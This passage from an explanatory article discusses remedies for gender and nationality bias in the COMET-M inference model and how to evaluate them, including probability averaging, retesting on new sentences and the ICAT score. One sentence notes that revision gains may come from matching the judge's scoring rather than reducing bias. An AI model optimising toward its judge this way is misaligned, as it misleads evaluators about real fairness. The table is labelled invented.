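Both parts run from 0 to 1, and α sets their relative importance. In another version, the judge explains what is wrong with a word and the first model revises it. This version worked best in tests on four models in English and Urdu, raising the average fairness score by up to 0.40. Since the same judge guided the revisions and scored the results, some of the gain may come from matching the judge's scoring rather than from reducing bias.

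Reranking would be easy to add to COMET, which can already return ten candidates per question. But a judge that evaluates one inference at a time can't detect a difference in rates. "To be with her children" is a fair reason for one doctor to leave a country, and is a problem only if the model gives it far more often for women than for men.

A developer could avoid this by running the model on both versions of the sentence and averaging the probabilities:

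P′(i | e) = ½ [P(i | she, e) + P(i | he, e)]

where i is the inference, with its pronouns adjusted, and e is the event. The gap between "he" and "she" would then be zero by design, whatever the model had learned. Averaging over nationalities is riskier, because it would also remove correct differences, such as what people eat for breakfast.

### How to check a remedy

Any of these remedies can lower a bias score without making the model fairer, so the tester should repeat the swap test with new events and new wording. The table shows invented results for two remedies.

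| Measure | No remedy | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups, sentences used to develop the remedy | 12 points | 2 points | 5 points |
| Gap between groups, new sentences | 12 points | 10 points | 6 points |
| Inferences that people accept as valid | 80% | 79% | 78% |
| Correct answers where the country matters | 75% | 74% | 40% |

Remedy A looks better than Remedy B on the original sentences but hardly works on new ones. Remedy B halves the gap on new sentences, but the model loses much of its information about countries.

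The tester also needs to read some of the output, because swap tests and standard exams can miss failures. In *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025), a steered model completed "Women are not suitable for" with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be", which barely makes sense and is hardly an improvement. In *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026), a steered model turned "Boys are careless" into a statement that people of all genders lack awareness and responsibility. A swap test would find no difference between boys and girls here, although the statement is insulting to both. In the study by Islam and colleagues, steering left the scores of all five models unchanged on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, but MMLU doesn't measure whether an inference about a person makes sense.

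Chand and colleagues combine quality and bias in one score:

ICAT = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

L and S are the language score and the stereotype score that Parihar and colleagues also used, with ideal values of 100 and 50. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 has a combined score of 72. If a remedy lowers S to 55 but also lowers L to 78, the combined score falls to 70.2, so the model is worse overall by this measure.

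By this measure, their remedies significantly improved results for the targeted kind of bias in only 20.6% of cases and significantly worsened results for other kinds in 31.5%. Anyone who reduces COMET-M's pronoun bias should therefore retest its nationality bias, and vice versa.

Finally, the tester should check that the model still gives different answers where it should. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) evaluates debiasing prompts alongside Japanese cultural knowledge. For COMET-M, the tester could use Wang and colleagues' two measures of difference awareness. After a successful remedy, the model would still infer different wedding customs for Indian and American couples, but would no longer assume that a Cuban doctor who left the country was fleeing.
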